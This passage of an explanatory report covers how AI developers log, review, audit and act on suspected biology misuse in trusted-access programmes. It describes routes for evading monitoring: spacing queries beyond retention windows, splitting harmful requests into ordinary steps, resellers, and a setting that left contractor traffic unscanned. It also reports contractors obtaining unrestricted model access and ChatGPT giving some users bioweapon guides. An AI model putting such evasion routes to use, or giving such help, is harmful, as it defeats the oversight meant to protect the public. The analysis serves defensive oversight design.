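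This matters most when the danger lies in a combination of queries. Suppose that two queries look harmless separately but worrying together, and that a user sends them at random times during the 180 days. The log will hold both at once only if they fall within 30 days of each other, and the chance of that is 11/36, or about 31%. More generally, if the window covers a fraction *w* of the project, the chance that the log ever holds all *n* queries together is:

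*n* × *w*^(*n*−1) − (*n*−1) × *w*^*n*

With *w* equal to one sixth, this comes to about 7% for three queries and 0.3% for five. The figures for an ordinary project would be higher, because scientists work on one problem at a time and so ask their questions close together. A patient attacker who has read the retention policy could reduce the figures to zero by waiting a month between queries.

Developers keep flagged material for longer. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, if a classifier flags a chat as a violation, the company keeps the prompts and outputs for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. OpenAI may keep logs beyond 30 days, with no set maximum, where the law requires it or where this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm.

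A query that Anthropic's classifier flags on day 10 could therefore still be available on day 180. The exception solves only part of the problem, because it doesn't cover queries that seemed harmless. If the first of two related queries wasn't flagged, Anthropic will normally have deleted it before the second arrives, so a reviewer will see only the second.

A university that keeps transcripts for six years could read the whole 180-day project. Its log may therefore be the only complete record of slow misuse, which is reassuring only if the university is honest.

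### Protecting a log from alteration

A log is weak evidence if someone could have changed it without being noticed. An insider with administrator rights might want to delete a query, and an employee of the developer might want to hide that they had read a customer's unpublished results.

One standard protection is hash chaining. A hash function turns any piece of text into a short code of fixed length, and even a tiny change to the text produces a different code. When the system writes entry number *n*, it calculates a code from the new entry and the code before it:

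code(*n*) = hash(code(*n*−1), entry(*n*))

If someone later edits entry 50, its code no longer matches the entry, and correcting the code breaks the link to entry 51. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every code from 50 onwards, so the system should regularly send its latest code to someone outside that person's control. If a university receives the code every Friday, it can find out whether anyone at the developer has since rewritten Thursday's entries.

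Hash chaining can work with a 30-day deletion rule. The chain can contain a hash of each conversation instead of its text, so the developer can delete the text and keep the hash. Years later, a university could use that hash to show that its own copy of the conversation was genuine.

Hash chaining reveals changes but doesn't prevent them. Write-once storage prevents anyone from altering or deleting an entry before a set date, which under Anthropic's rule would be 30 days after the entry. Organisations can also apply separation of duties to the log so that, for example, a lab head who uses the model cannot delete the lab's transcripts.

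Each time a reviewer reads retained data, Anthropic records it in what it calls a "tamper-proof log" that reviewers cannot suppress or modify. This protects customers from curious employees. When describing this log, Anthropic does not claim that the log of the conversations themselves is also tamper-proof.

Customer-held storage makes that second log harder to protect. The Stack reports that customers of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards will store the data under their own retention policies. An administrator at a dishonest institution might delete a week of embarrassing records, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how its software would detect this. Anthropic could keep a chain of codes for each customer, which would reveal missing entries without giving Anthropic their content.

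### Where the logs run out

Protecting a log against alteration doesn't help if an entry was wrong when the system wrote it. If a student borrows a postdoc's login, a hash chain preserves the wrong name. API logs can also fail to identify individual users even when nobody has broken a rule. If a laboratory builds an internal tool on GPT-Rosalind and twenty scientists use it through one API key (the password that lets software call the model), OpenAI may see a single user, so the laboratory's tool has to record who typed what.

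When organisations use Anthropic's models through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, the retained data stays in the cloud provider's environment, according to Anthropic. But Amazon apparently told customers in its June launch notice that their data would leave Amazon's "data and security boundary" once they opted into retention. That wording comes second-hand from Hacker Neus, a copy of a technology forum, and the arrangement may have changed since. A university that cares where its data is kept should get the answer in writing from its cloud provider. OpenAI does not currently offer GPT-Rosalind on Bedrock, so the question does not yet arise for that model there.

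When OpenAI's Codex agent runs locally, the model stays on OpenAI's servers, but the commands run on the laboratory's computer. OpenAI's HIPAA guide makes customers responsible for that computer, and its definition of the hosted service excludes the computer's terminal, logs, caches and history files. If a scientist edits the agent's script by hand and runs it again, OpenAI may not receive a record of the second run.

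Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and the developer can't see how people use the downloaded copies. An institution can log use of these models on its own servers, but not on a researcher's home computer. If a scientist's queries about a pathogen suddenly stop, the project may have ended, or the scientist may have moved it to a model that isn't logged.

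## How logs are reviewed and audited

A heavily used model produces far more conversations than a developer's staff could read, so software selects a small share for people to review. Even a complete log is little use if the software selects the wrong conversations.

### One query, from score to decision

The system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 lists what OpenAI wants its monitoring to find: signs of biological weapons work, malicious hacking, unauthorised access, and use that doesn't fit the customer's approved purpose. OpenAI looks for these using automated classifiers, indicators about the account or organisation, information from customers and, "where available", specialists who review risky activity.

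The system card doesn't put these steps in a fixed order, but they might plausibly run as follows for the influenza group that promised not to work with live virus. Someone using a member's account asks the model to plan an experiment that involves growing a live influenza strain. The classifier gives the exchange an (invented) score of 0.62 for biological risk, while the group's usual questions about sequences get about 0.04. The score puts the exchange in a queue for review, but OpenAI doesn't block this model's answers in real time, so the user may already have the plan.

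Software can then add what OpenAI knows about the account. If the same login asked eleven similar questions that week, the exchange should move up the queue. If the login was active in two countries within an hour, a stolen or shared password is a more likely explanation than a virologist with bad intentions. If four colleagues at the same organisation are also asking about live virus, the group has probably started a new project. OpenAI also watches for customers that leave security problems unresolved, which would make a stolen password more likely.

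A specialist who reads the exchange can judge things that a score doesn't measure, such as whether the experiment is a normal way to test a vaccine. The specialist also compares the experiment with the approved purpose, and here the mismatch is plain because the group stated its purpose narrowly. The mismatch doesn't prove misuse, since the university may have approved live work in January and forgotten to tell OpenAI. A sensible reviewer would ask the group leader to explain, perhaps add some monitoring in the meantime, and take harsher measures only if the explanation makes no sense.

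OpenAI says its review process depends on how the customer uses the model and what information OpenAI has. If the customer has zero data retention, the specialist may have nothing to read. The system card gives no thresholds, staffing figures or deadlines, so an outsider can't tell how long a flagged exchange waits for review.

### Why OpenAI watches the weaker tier more closely

OpenAI gives no reason on its help page for monitoring Discovery more strictly than Research. It vets Research applicants more heavily, which is probably part of the reason.

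Discovery runs on Rosalind 5.5, so an organisation that has passed only the lighter review gets a model that itself refuses few requests. OpenAI's closer monitoring may be meant to compensate for this.

Strict monitoring would also work less well in Research. Discovery customers mostly review papers, analyse data and plan everyday experiments, so a question about making a virus more transmissible stands out. In a group that studies transmission, the same question is routine, and a classifier strict enough to catch it every time would flag much of the group's ordinary work. But with lighter monitoring, an insider who gets through the heavier vetting has the most capable model and less attention from OpenAI.

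### Why most flags are false

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. As an illustration, imagine that a developer receives a million queries a day, of which ten are harmful. Its classifier catches 90% of the harmful queries and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. On an average day it raises 9 true flags and about 1,000 false ones, so the share of flags that are real is:

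9 ÷ (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

If a specialist needs five minutes to review each flag, the day's flags take 84 hours, more than ten people can do in a working day. Those people will also learn within a week that almost all flags are false alarms, and may read the next real one less carefully.

Even if the classifier caught all ten harmful queries, the share of flags that are real would rise only to about 1%. Reducing false alarms would help more, but the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1,000 in a million to about 9 in a million to make half the flags real.

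A trusted-access programme has much less traffic, but its users routinely discuss pathogens. If the programme handled 20,000 queries a day and the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of them, reviewers would face the same 1,000 false flags from a fiftieth of the traffic. Good vetting also makes harmful queries rarer, so an even smaller share of the flags will be correct.

One remedy for false alarms is a second, slower filter that rereads whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic uses this method to monitor its staff's AI agents for misbehaviour. The second filter cut false alarms about 185-fold, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator thezvi's review of Anthropic's August 2026 report of the same name. Staff then read around 50 cases a week. But the filter also threw out many true alarms, and in two instances most of them.

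A filter like that, applied to the million queries, would leave about five false flags and perhaps four true ones. Specialists could read all nine carefully in a morning, but they would never see five harmful exchanges that the first classifier had caught. A filter for biology might do better or worse, since Anthropic's figures come from a different problem.

### Scoring a user's history

Reviewers can also group flags by user instead of judging each query separately. Suppose 10,000 users sent the million queries, 100 each, and one user sent all ten harmful ones. If false alarms fall on the other users at random, only one or two of them will get three or more flags, and the harmful user almost certainly will too. A reviewer who opens only the accounts with three or more flags would read two or three accounts instead of 1,009 separate exchanges.

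Weak evidence from many queries adds up. For each query, a scoring system can estimate how much more likely someone planning harm would be to send it than an honest scientist, then multiply the results. Ten queries that an attacker is twice as likely to send give a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If one user in 10,000 is an attacker, those ten queries raise the chance that the user is an attacker from 0.01% to about 9%. That is a good reason to read the account's log, though not nearly enough to accuse anyone.

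The arithmetic treats each query as separate evidence, which fits biology poorly because false alarms are concentrated among people who study dangerous things. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 users are honest virologists and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of their queries. About 88 of them will get three or more flags, and the reviewer will have to find one attacker among about 90 similar-looking accounts. Giving virologists a higher threshold would shorten the list, but it would also help an attacker who is a virologist.

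The other problem is that each step of a harmful project can look ordinary. Growing cells, purifying a protein and checking whether a sample survives storage are all routine in vaccine work. If an attacker and an honest scientist are equally likely to ask each question, each one multiplies the odds that the user is an attacker by 1, so the odds stay the same however many questions reviewers read. A longer history helps only if one is at least slightly more likely than the other to ask some of the questions.

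A reviewer might still find a hint of misuse in the order or combination of the questions. Comparing the questions with the laboratory's stated purpose is probably the best check, since a question that is ordinary for biologists in general may be odd for that laboratory.

### Reading a random sample

The classifier flags only what it can recognise, so a developer has to read some unflagged conversations to find out what it misses.

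Let *q* be the share of sessions that are telling, meaning that a careful reader would recognise them as misuse. The chance that one random session is not telling is 1 − *q*, and the chance that none of *n* random sessions is telling is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

| Share of sessions that are telling | Read 50 | Read 300 | Read 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
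| 1% | 39% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 3% | 26% |

If a share *q* of sessions show signs of a problem, a reviewer needs to read about 3 ÷ *q* randomly chosen sessions for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. That is feasible when *q* is 1% (about 300 sessions) and expensive when it is 0.01% (about 30,000).

The figures in the table apply only if readers recognise every telling session they read. If they recognise only half, and 1% of sessions are telling, reading 300 sessions gives a 78% chance of recognising at least one, instead of 95%.

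The chance of finding a problem also depends on which sessions are sampled. If a programme has 100 laboratories of equal size, and 1% of the sessions at just one of them would reveal a problem, those sessions are 0.01% of the programme's total. Reading 300 sessions drawn from the whole programme then has a 3% chance of finding one. Reading 300 from that laboratory has a 95% chance, but the developer doesn't know which laboratory it is, and reading 300 from each means reading 30,000. A developer could reasonably take a small sample from every laboratory and a larger one from those with the riskiest projects or unusual account activity. A short retention window also limits what can be sampled, because the developer can read only the sessions it still has.

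Every conversation and agent step should have some chance of being reviewed. Anthropic's internal monitoring skips steps in which an AI agent uses no tools, on the theory that such steps can't do harm. In the same review, thezvi objects that no activity should be completely safe from monitoring, even if the designers can't think of how it could be harmful. This applies to human insiders too, since a scientist intent on misuse who learns that reviewers never sample short chats will use short chats. Even a 0.1% chance of review would create some risk of detection in every conversation.

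### Checking the institution's controls

Reading a log is one kind of audit. Another is checking whether the institution really has the controls it promised.

An auditor could make several checks without reading a scientist's conversations. The auditor could compare the list of approved accounts with the university's personnel records, then choose ten names at random and ask the lab head what each person is working on. The auditor could also send a test message to the misconduct hotline to see whether anybody answers.

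An audit can produce very different results from a log review. A university might pass an audit of its controls while its logs show an approved virologist misusing the model. A laboratory whose queries are all harmless might have left thirty former students with working logins. Combining the developer's records with the university's would catch some problems that neither can see alone. For example, the developer knows that an account was active in August, but only the university knows that its owner left in June. If the university sent a list of current members every three months, software could compare it with the active accounts in seconds.

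OpenAI says it tries to monitor for customers that fail to maintain their access controls, but in the system card it describes no visits or inspections like those governments carry out at laboratories with dangerous pathogens. It probably learns of most failures from the customer's own answers, or after something has gone wrong.

### "Know Your Scientist"

In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose combining vetting by institutions with monitoring by developers for AI tools that design proteins and genetic sequences. Their proposal adapts banking's know-your-customer rules, which require banks to check who their customers are and watch their transactions for signs of money laundering. They argue that software can't reliably predict whether a new design is dangerous, so developers should rely more on knowing who is asking.

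A researcher would apply through their institution, which confirms their identity and role and vouches for the project. The company hosting the tool decides which institutions it trusts, and refuses anyone on government exclusion lists, such as sanctions lists. Researchers without an institution need one to sponsor them.

Once the researcher starts work, software compares each generated sequence with those of known pathogens and checks it for hazardous functions. The host may freeze a flagged result until someone has reviewed it. Other software tracks the researcher's behaviour over time, adding up signals such as repeated flags or unexpected patterns of access. A person must review these signals before the researcher loses access.

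Feldman and colleagues give the example of two users who generate similar virus-like sequences. One is developing an influenza vaccine, so the reviewer lets the work continue. The other said they were analysing the genomes of mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce its energy, so the reviewer investigates further. Checking against the stated purpose is useful because it is easier to judge whether someone has a reason to make a sequence than whether the sequence is dangerous. But a malicious member of the influenza laboratory would pass the same check, so the scheme should work best against people who stray outside their field and worst against insiders who misuse the work they were hired to do. Feldman and colleagues accept that slow, careful misuse by someone with a genuine affiliation would remain hard to detect.

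Feldman and colleagues offer no pilot, data or test of the scheme. They base their case on the comparison with banks and on the vetting that research institutions already do. They note that payment systems still handle enormous volumes despite identity checks and monitoring. This is decent evidence that customers will put up with the checks, but much weaker evidence that the checks catch criminals. Banks can also tune their alarms using a long record of proven laundering, while biosecurity has far fewer proven cases. Feldman and colleagues say that hosts would have to set the thresholds by experience, and they leave review times and appeals to the hosts as well.

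Human review before every penalty is realistic in a small programme but would be much harder across a developer's whole business. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts for all causes in the second half of 2025, or about 7,900 a day, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Specialists could hardly have read the logs behind each ban.

OpenAI's programme already resembles the proposal in that institutions vouch for their users and reviewers compare activity with an approved purpose. OpenAI could therefore supply some of the missing evidence, such as how many flags its specialists read in a year, how many led to questions for the customer, and how many turned out to be misuse.

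### Eleven months without flags

Review and auditing depend on conversations reaching the review system. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed a large failure in which conversations did not reach it, in the section on chemical and biological weapons.

Anthropic pays contractors, through outside vendors, to talk to its models and give feedback on the answers. In May 2025, it first deployed models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but those classifiers did not run on any of the contractors' traffic until April 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that about 50,000 people had access without these classifiers and produced roughly 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

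The vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic concluded that many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about. It conceded in a footnote that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged, so no reviewer received an alert. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, but no record of which ones reviewers should read.

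To find what it had missed, Anthropic ran another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, over every message the contractors had sent. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, or about one for every 111,000 exchanges. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems. Another 378 came from red-teaming exercises, in which people try to get dangerous answers so that the developer can fix the weakness. Staff read the remaining 62 transcripts and a random 30 of the red-team ones.

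The scan shows that a developer can search a huge log after the fact and narrow it to a set of transcripts small enough for people to review. The small set is less reassuring the more dangerous transcripts the model missed. The model screened what people asked, and, as with single queries, a patient user could have split a harmful request into steps that looked ordinary.

A sample of 30 was too small for the red-team transcripts. According to Constantin, the job that Anthropic thought would have suited an attacker was in red-teaming, which provides a perfect excuse for asking about weapons. If four of the 378 red-team transcripts had been real attempts, a random sample of 30 would have had only about a 28% chance of including any of them. A few people could have read all 378 in a few days.

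Anthropic's main concern afterwards was that it might have other gaps like this one, according to thezvi, who agrees. In that part of the report, Anthropic also raised a risk rating it had given in February from "very low" to "low".

Trusted-access programmes depend on the same kind of switch, although these contractors were not scientists with elevated access. In 2025 Anthropic described giving some manually vetted users access to models without the restrictions of its blocking classifiers. OpenAI runs GPT-Rosalind-5.5 without real-time blocking. In both cases the developer deliberately turns off blocking and relies on monitoring to compensate. If one setting controls both, turning off blocking can also turn off monitoring without anyone noticing.

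The simplest protection is to control blocking and logging separately, so that no exemption from blocking can affect logging. A developer should also compare the number of exchanges its servers handle each day with the number its classifiers score. If the servers handled 400,000 contractor exchanges in a day and the classifiers scored none of them, this comparison would expose the problem by the next morning.

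The same report describes a smaller incident that had a better outcome. A few contractors found a way to get an API key for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, and could talk to it without restrictions. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low, which it could do quickly because it knew whose conversations to read.

### Who audits the developer

A university that signs up for elevated access has to trust that the developer's monitoring works, and has few ways to check. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group approved the safeguards plan for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, but the group is internal. Anthropic has a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Such a certificate covers the management system, so a company could hold one even if a wrong setting kept millions of conversations from its reviewers.

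Outsiders have examined parts of Anthropic's risk reports. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed one section of the February 2026 report with access to some unpublished material. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response. The review was useful, but it covered the automation of research and development, not the contractors' traffic, which went without bioweapon classifiers throughout that winter.

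Anthropic has no firm obligation to get such reviews. Anthropic says in its safety policy that it will "work towards a practice of" seeking public external review of its risk reports, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic, can request an outside review but had not done so for the August report.

Politicians can question companies, though usually after an incident. The Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, wrote a letter criticising Anthropic over security incidents during tests of its models' hacking abilities. The earliest happened in April 2026, and nobody noticed for about three months. Anthropic started reviewing the transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter isn't about biology, but as with the contractor gap, the company had the records and hadn't reviewed them.

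An outside auditor could test a developer's monitoring without reading any scientist's work. The developer would give the auditor accounts for every access route that customers and contractors use. The auditor would send agreed test queries that ought to be flagged, and count how many reached a reviewer. If 60 random tests all reached a reviewer, the auditor could be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such queries fail to reach one, by the same formula as for random samples. On the contractors' platforms, the first test query would have revealed the monitoring gap.

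## Reporting suspected misuse and withdrawing access

A postdoc who sees a colleague planning an unapproved experiment can't switch off the model, and a developer that sees a strange query can't check what is in the laboratory's freezer. Whoever first suspects misuse usually has to tell someone else before anyone can stop it. Reports can take four routes:

| Route | What triggers a report | Who decides | Does US law require it? |
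|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague to institution | Any concern the institution's policy covers | The colleague | No general duty, but some legal protection |
| Institution to developer | Unauthorised access, misuse or a breach of the terms | The institution | No, but OpenAI's contract does |
| Developer to government | At OpenAI, an "imminent and credible" risk of harm | The developer | Generally not |
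| Developer to other developers | Usually a user who is active on several companies' models | The developer | No known duty |

### From a colleague to the developer

Under OpenAI's biology addendum, institutions decide how their reporting channels protect people who speak up. US law bars an employer with a federal contract or grant from punishing an employee for reporting a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to a manager responsible for investigating misconduct. This should cover the many university virologists who work on federal grants. It may not cover an unpaid student, and the statute's list of people to whom an employee can safely report does not include a software supplier. A postdoc who distrusts the lab head is therefore better protected reporting to the university's misconduct office than to OpenAI.

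The institution then has 24 hours to tell OpenAI about "suspected or actual unauthorized access", misuse or compromise of the access, or "any terms violations". OpenAI sets no minimum level of seriousness, so a university would have to report a postdoc who lent a login to a visiting student for an afternoon.

The addendum also leaves it unclear when the 24 hours begin. Suppose a student mentions the borrowed login to the lab head on Friday evening, and the lab head tells the university's insider-threat lead on Monday. The university is already in breach if the 24 hours began on Friday, but has until Tuesday if they began when the lead found out. A cautious institution would assume the earlier time and tell everyone in the lab whom to call at weekends.

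The short deadline makes sense for a stolen password, because the university can confirm the theft quickly and the thief may already be using the model. The deadline is harder to meet when the suspicion is about the research itself, because finding out whether an odd experiment had approval may take a week. In that case, the university can still send a short first notice with the account, the date and the reason for concern, and supply the rest later.

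An institution also has a reason not to report small breaches, because a report would give OpenAI grounds to end its access and the addendum offers no leniency for reporting. Staying silent is a further breach, but OpenAI may never find out about it. OpenAI could easily weaken this incentive by promising that no one will lose access solely because of a minor breach that is promptly reported.

The 24-hour rule is part of the programme for OpenAI's mainline models. In the system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI mentions contractual security requirements but gives no reporting deadline, so customers of that model would have to check their own contracts for one.

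### When a developer tells the authorities

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains how the company decides whether to call the police. Trained staff review a flagged account in context. If they see signs of serious real-world harm, they refer the case for a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria. OpenAI notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It keeps the criteria flexible because a user may never state the target, the means and the time of an attack.

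OpenAI wrote this policy mainly about shootings, bombings and threats, and it fits biology awkwardly. Someone a year away from growing a dangerous virus may be a credible threat but not an imminent one. The specialists OpenAI mentions as helping with difficult cases are experts in mental health and behaviour, who could not judge whether an experiment makes sense as vaccine research.

A government can also ask for data, but only about a user it already knows of. OpenAI (2026) says in its policy on such requests, in force since January 2026, that it will disclose user data in response to valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that an emergency involves a danger of death or serious physical injury.

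OpenAI has referred few cases to the police, usually about 15 to 30 a year, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI's investigators argued for referring many more. Its lawyers wanted more privacy for users, and the company pointed to the distress that police can cause when they arrive unannounced at a young person's home. In a separate case, staff wanted to alert the police about a user who had described gun violence over several days, but OpenAI's leaders declined. In February 2026, that user allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, and the company says it would refer the account today.

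The Journal also reported that since the summer of 2025, hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons or poisons, and that some received step-by-step guides, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not alert any authority, and had no legal duty to. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries* explains that US law does not currently require AI companies to report most such requests.

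Many of those users were probably curious or foolish, and sending police to hundreds of homes would itself have done harm. A scientist with elevated access, however, may have the skill and the laboratory to act on an answer. This is a good argument for a lower reporting threshold in trusted-access programmes, with the first referral going to public-health or biosecurity officials who can judge the science. OpenAI has not published a separate threshold for these programmes.

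A bill that Congressman Nathaniel Moran introduced in June 2026 would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Developers could send a first report and add to it later. The bill covers biological threats but focuses mainly on what models can do and whether anyone has stolen them, so a virologist's suspicious queries might not count as an incident.

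Outsiders may soon have better figures. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 and update it every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. The figures would be more useful if OpenAI counted biology referrals separately.

### Anthropic's five biology cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives a rare account of what a developer does when it suspects scientists of misuse. It describes five cases in which researchers used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in ways that could support biological weapons development. None of them was in a vetted programme. They got round Anthropic's regional restrictions, often through resellers, and used its less restricted Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

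The first case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, in ways that would affect how well it spread and escaped immunity. Such work could help develop vaccines or make the virus more dangerous. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. This worried Anthropic enough to investigate, even though the classifier had blocked every related exchange.

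Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, at civilian and military institutions in countries where Anthropic does not sell its models. The platform hid its users' locations and used zero data retention to hide what they asked. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks the platform relied on, and told the affected AI companies and government authorities, but the operator was back within days. The platform's users continued to reach Claude, and the chikungunya work moved forward, with Claude helping to edit the written results. Anthropic concluded from those documents that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

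The second case involved a researcher studying how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals and causes disease outside the lungs. Over several weeks, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about study design, data analysis and writing. The plan was at an early stage, but it included engineering viruses with mutations linked to airborne spread between mammals. Labels on the researcher's data suggested that the group had physical samples. The same knowledge could help public-health laboratories recognise a dangerous natural strain early.

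Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so the researcher used two weaker ones, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited and mostly clerical help. This is plausible given the models' age, but Anthropic is judging its own product, and the researcher evidently found the help useful enough to send thousands of messages. Anthropic does not explain what first drew its attention to the account.

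In the third case, a customer of a reseller used Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour, including the hypothesis, experimental design and statistics. The application came from a state-linked infectious-disease laboratory and concerned the genes that help orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox, disable the immune system. It proposed to show that deleting one such gene weakened the virus in mice. That is a normal way to study a virus and a step towards safer vaccines, but knowing which genes matter would also help someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen them. Claude answered, and the classifiers did not intervene, because the application was explicitly about weakening the virus. More than a dozen unrelated customers used the reseller's account, which sent tens of thousands of messages within days.

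The fourth researcher built an atlas of venom toxins and a system for designing new ones. The stated aim was to find painkillers, antidepressants and other drugs. But the atlas also covered paralysing molecules, and some of the toxins were under export controls agreed by the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that tries to stop the spread of materials for chemical and biological weapons. The researcher belonged to a state-supported programme, and international compliance assessments had already raised concerns about work on this class of toxins in that location.

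The fifth researcher redesigned toxins by computer for a national research programme, again mostly with medical aims. The work also involved a bacterial toxin and a protein from a haemorrhagic-fever virus. The researcher wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude and told it to describe both vaguely. That could be an attempt to hide something dangerous, though scientists also write vaguely to protect unpublished results.

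Anthropic's classifier let through most of the work in the two toxin cases by design, because it exists mainly to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic banned both researchers in May for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude, a violation the company could prove without settling whether the science was dangerous. In a vetted programme, a false attestation can also be grounds for withdrawing access without settling that question.

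Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. It also points out that a scientist may not know what the work is for. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons, and most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research. If a reviewer had asked one of them what an experiment was for, the researcher might have given a wrong answer without intending to deceive.

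Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries because identifying working scientists or their laboratories could have exposed them to harm. It also says it withheld the specific biological agents, although it names chikungunya and bird flu, so it presumably means strains and individual toxins. Withholding these details is fair to people who may be innocent, but it prevents outsiders from checking the cases.

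Readers also can't tell whom Anthropic informed about most of the cases. The chikungunya case is the only one in which it specifies that it told governments and other AI companies. Otherwise it says that it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", without giving a threshold like OpenAI's. It also doesn't mention contacting any of the scientists' institutions. Leaving an institution out may have been sensible where it was part of the concern, but a vetted programme would normally contact the institution first.

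Anthropic wrote that laboratory tests of its models can't show that anyone would really use AI to develop biological weapons. It presented the cases in which it says it disrupted scientists using Claude as real-world evidence that such tests can't provide. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* mistakenly applies this limitation to the cases themselves. The cases are still modest evidence. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, most of the roughly 35 research efforts it found were ordinary civilian science.

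Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer advanced biology capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence, also wants to limit such tools to trusted researchers. He told The New York Times (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, 2026) that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons. Anthropic has an interest in its conclusion because it sells such access, but the toxin cases support it. A classifier that allowed painkiller research also allowed work on molecules that paralyse, and information about the researcher and the institution might have distinguished the two.

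### Measures short of revocation

A developer that can only ban or ignore a user will often choose badly. In the GPT-Rosalind-5.5 system card, OpenAI reserves the right to take four milder measures as well as revocation. Here is how each might apply to the university influenza group whose member asked about growing live virus:

| Measure | What OpenAI might do | When it would make sense |
|---|---|---|
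| More monitoring | Have a specialist read a larger sample of the group's sessions for a month | The query is odd but could be innocent |
| Request for information | Ask for the university's approval of live-virus work | One document could settle the matter |
| Narrower access | Limit the group to sequence analysis, or suspend one member | The concern involves one topic or one person |
| Required remediation | Make the university close old accounts and stop people sharing logins | The science is fine but the controls are poor |
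| Revocation | End the group's access | The university lied, or someone clearly sought help with a weapon |

OpenAI describes these measures as options and does not promise to try the mild ones first. That is reasonable, because starting with monitoring would be too slow a response to a user who asked for help making a weapon. But it leaves a laboratory unable to predict which measure a given breach will lead to. Publishing an example or two for each measure would help honest customers and reveal little to attackers.

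Some measures also depend on how the customer has set up access. If twenty scientists share one API key, OpenAI can't suspend one of them without cutting off the other nineteen. Giving each scientist an individual account avoids this problem.

### Termination at OpenAI's "sole discretion"

The addendum for OpenAI's mainline models gives the company wider powers. OpenAI may take any action it considers necessary, "in its sole discretion", to protect the safety, security and integrity of its services "or its business". This includes suspending or ending access without a refund, asking for more documents, and adding new conditions. The words "or its business" seem to let OpenAI drop a customer that has done nothing wrong but has become a legal or commercial embarrassment.

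The addendum does not require OpenAI to give notice before a suspension, give reasons afterwards or offer an appeal. A customer's main agreement with OpenAI may add some protection, so a university's lawyers should read the two together. OpenAI says in its community-safety policy that people can appeal enforcement decisions and that it reviews those appeals. But it wrote this for ChatGPT users and does not explain how an appeal by an institution with elevated access would work.

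OpenAI contracts with the organisation and can suspend the organisation's access to the programme, so one careless postdoc could in principle cause every approved group at a university to lose access. The addendum does not oblige OpenAI to go that far. A fair rule would be to suspend the individual first and extend the suspension to the lab only if the lab head was involved, colleagues knew and kept quiet, or the university refused to cooperate. If the university had lied about its controls, there would be a case for cutting off the whole university.

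The case for acting fast is that a user who keeps access during an investigation keeps getting answers, and a warning gives them time to download and delete whatever they can. Giving detailed reasons would also show an attacker what the classifiers detect.

Due process is important because most flags are false. A wrongly suspended lab may lose an experiment that it can't pause, or miss a grant deadline. A future employer may also hear of the suspicion, which a scientist can't easily disprove. Fair treatment also improves safety, because institutions will report more if they expect a hearing.

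Much of the conflict disappears if a developer treats suspension and revocation as separate decisions. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged user is planning harm, *C* the cost of a suspension to an honest lab, and *H* the harm that it prevents if the user is malicious. Suspending is worthwhile when the expected benefit, *p* × *H*, exceeds the expected cost, (1 − *p*) × *C*. Rearranged, that is:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*)

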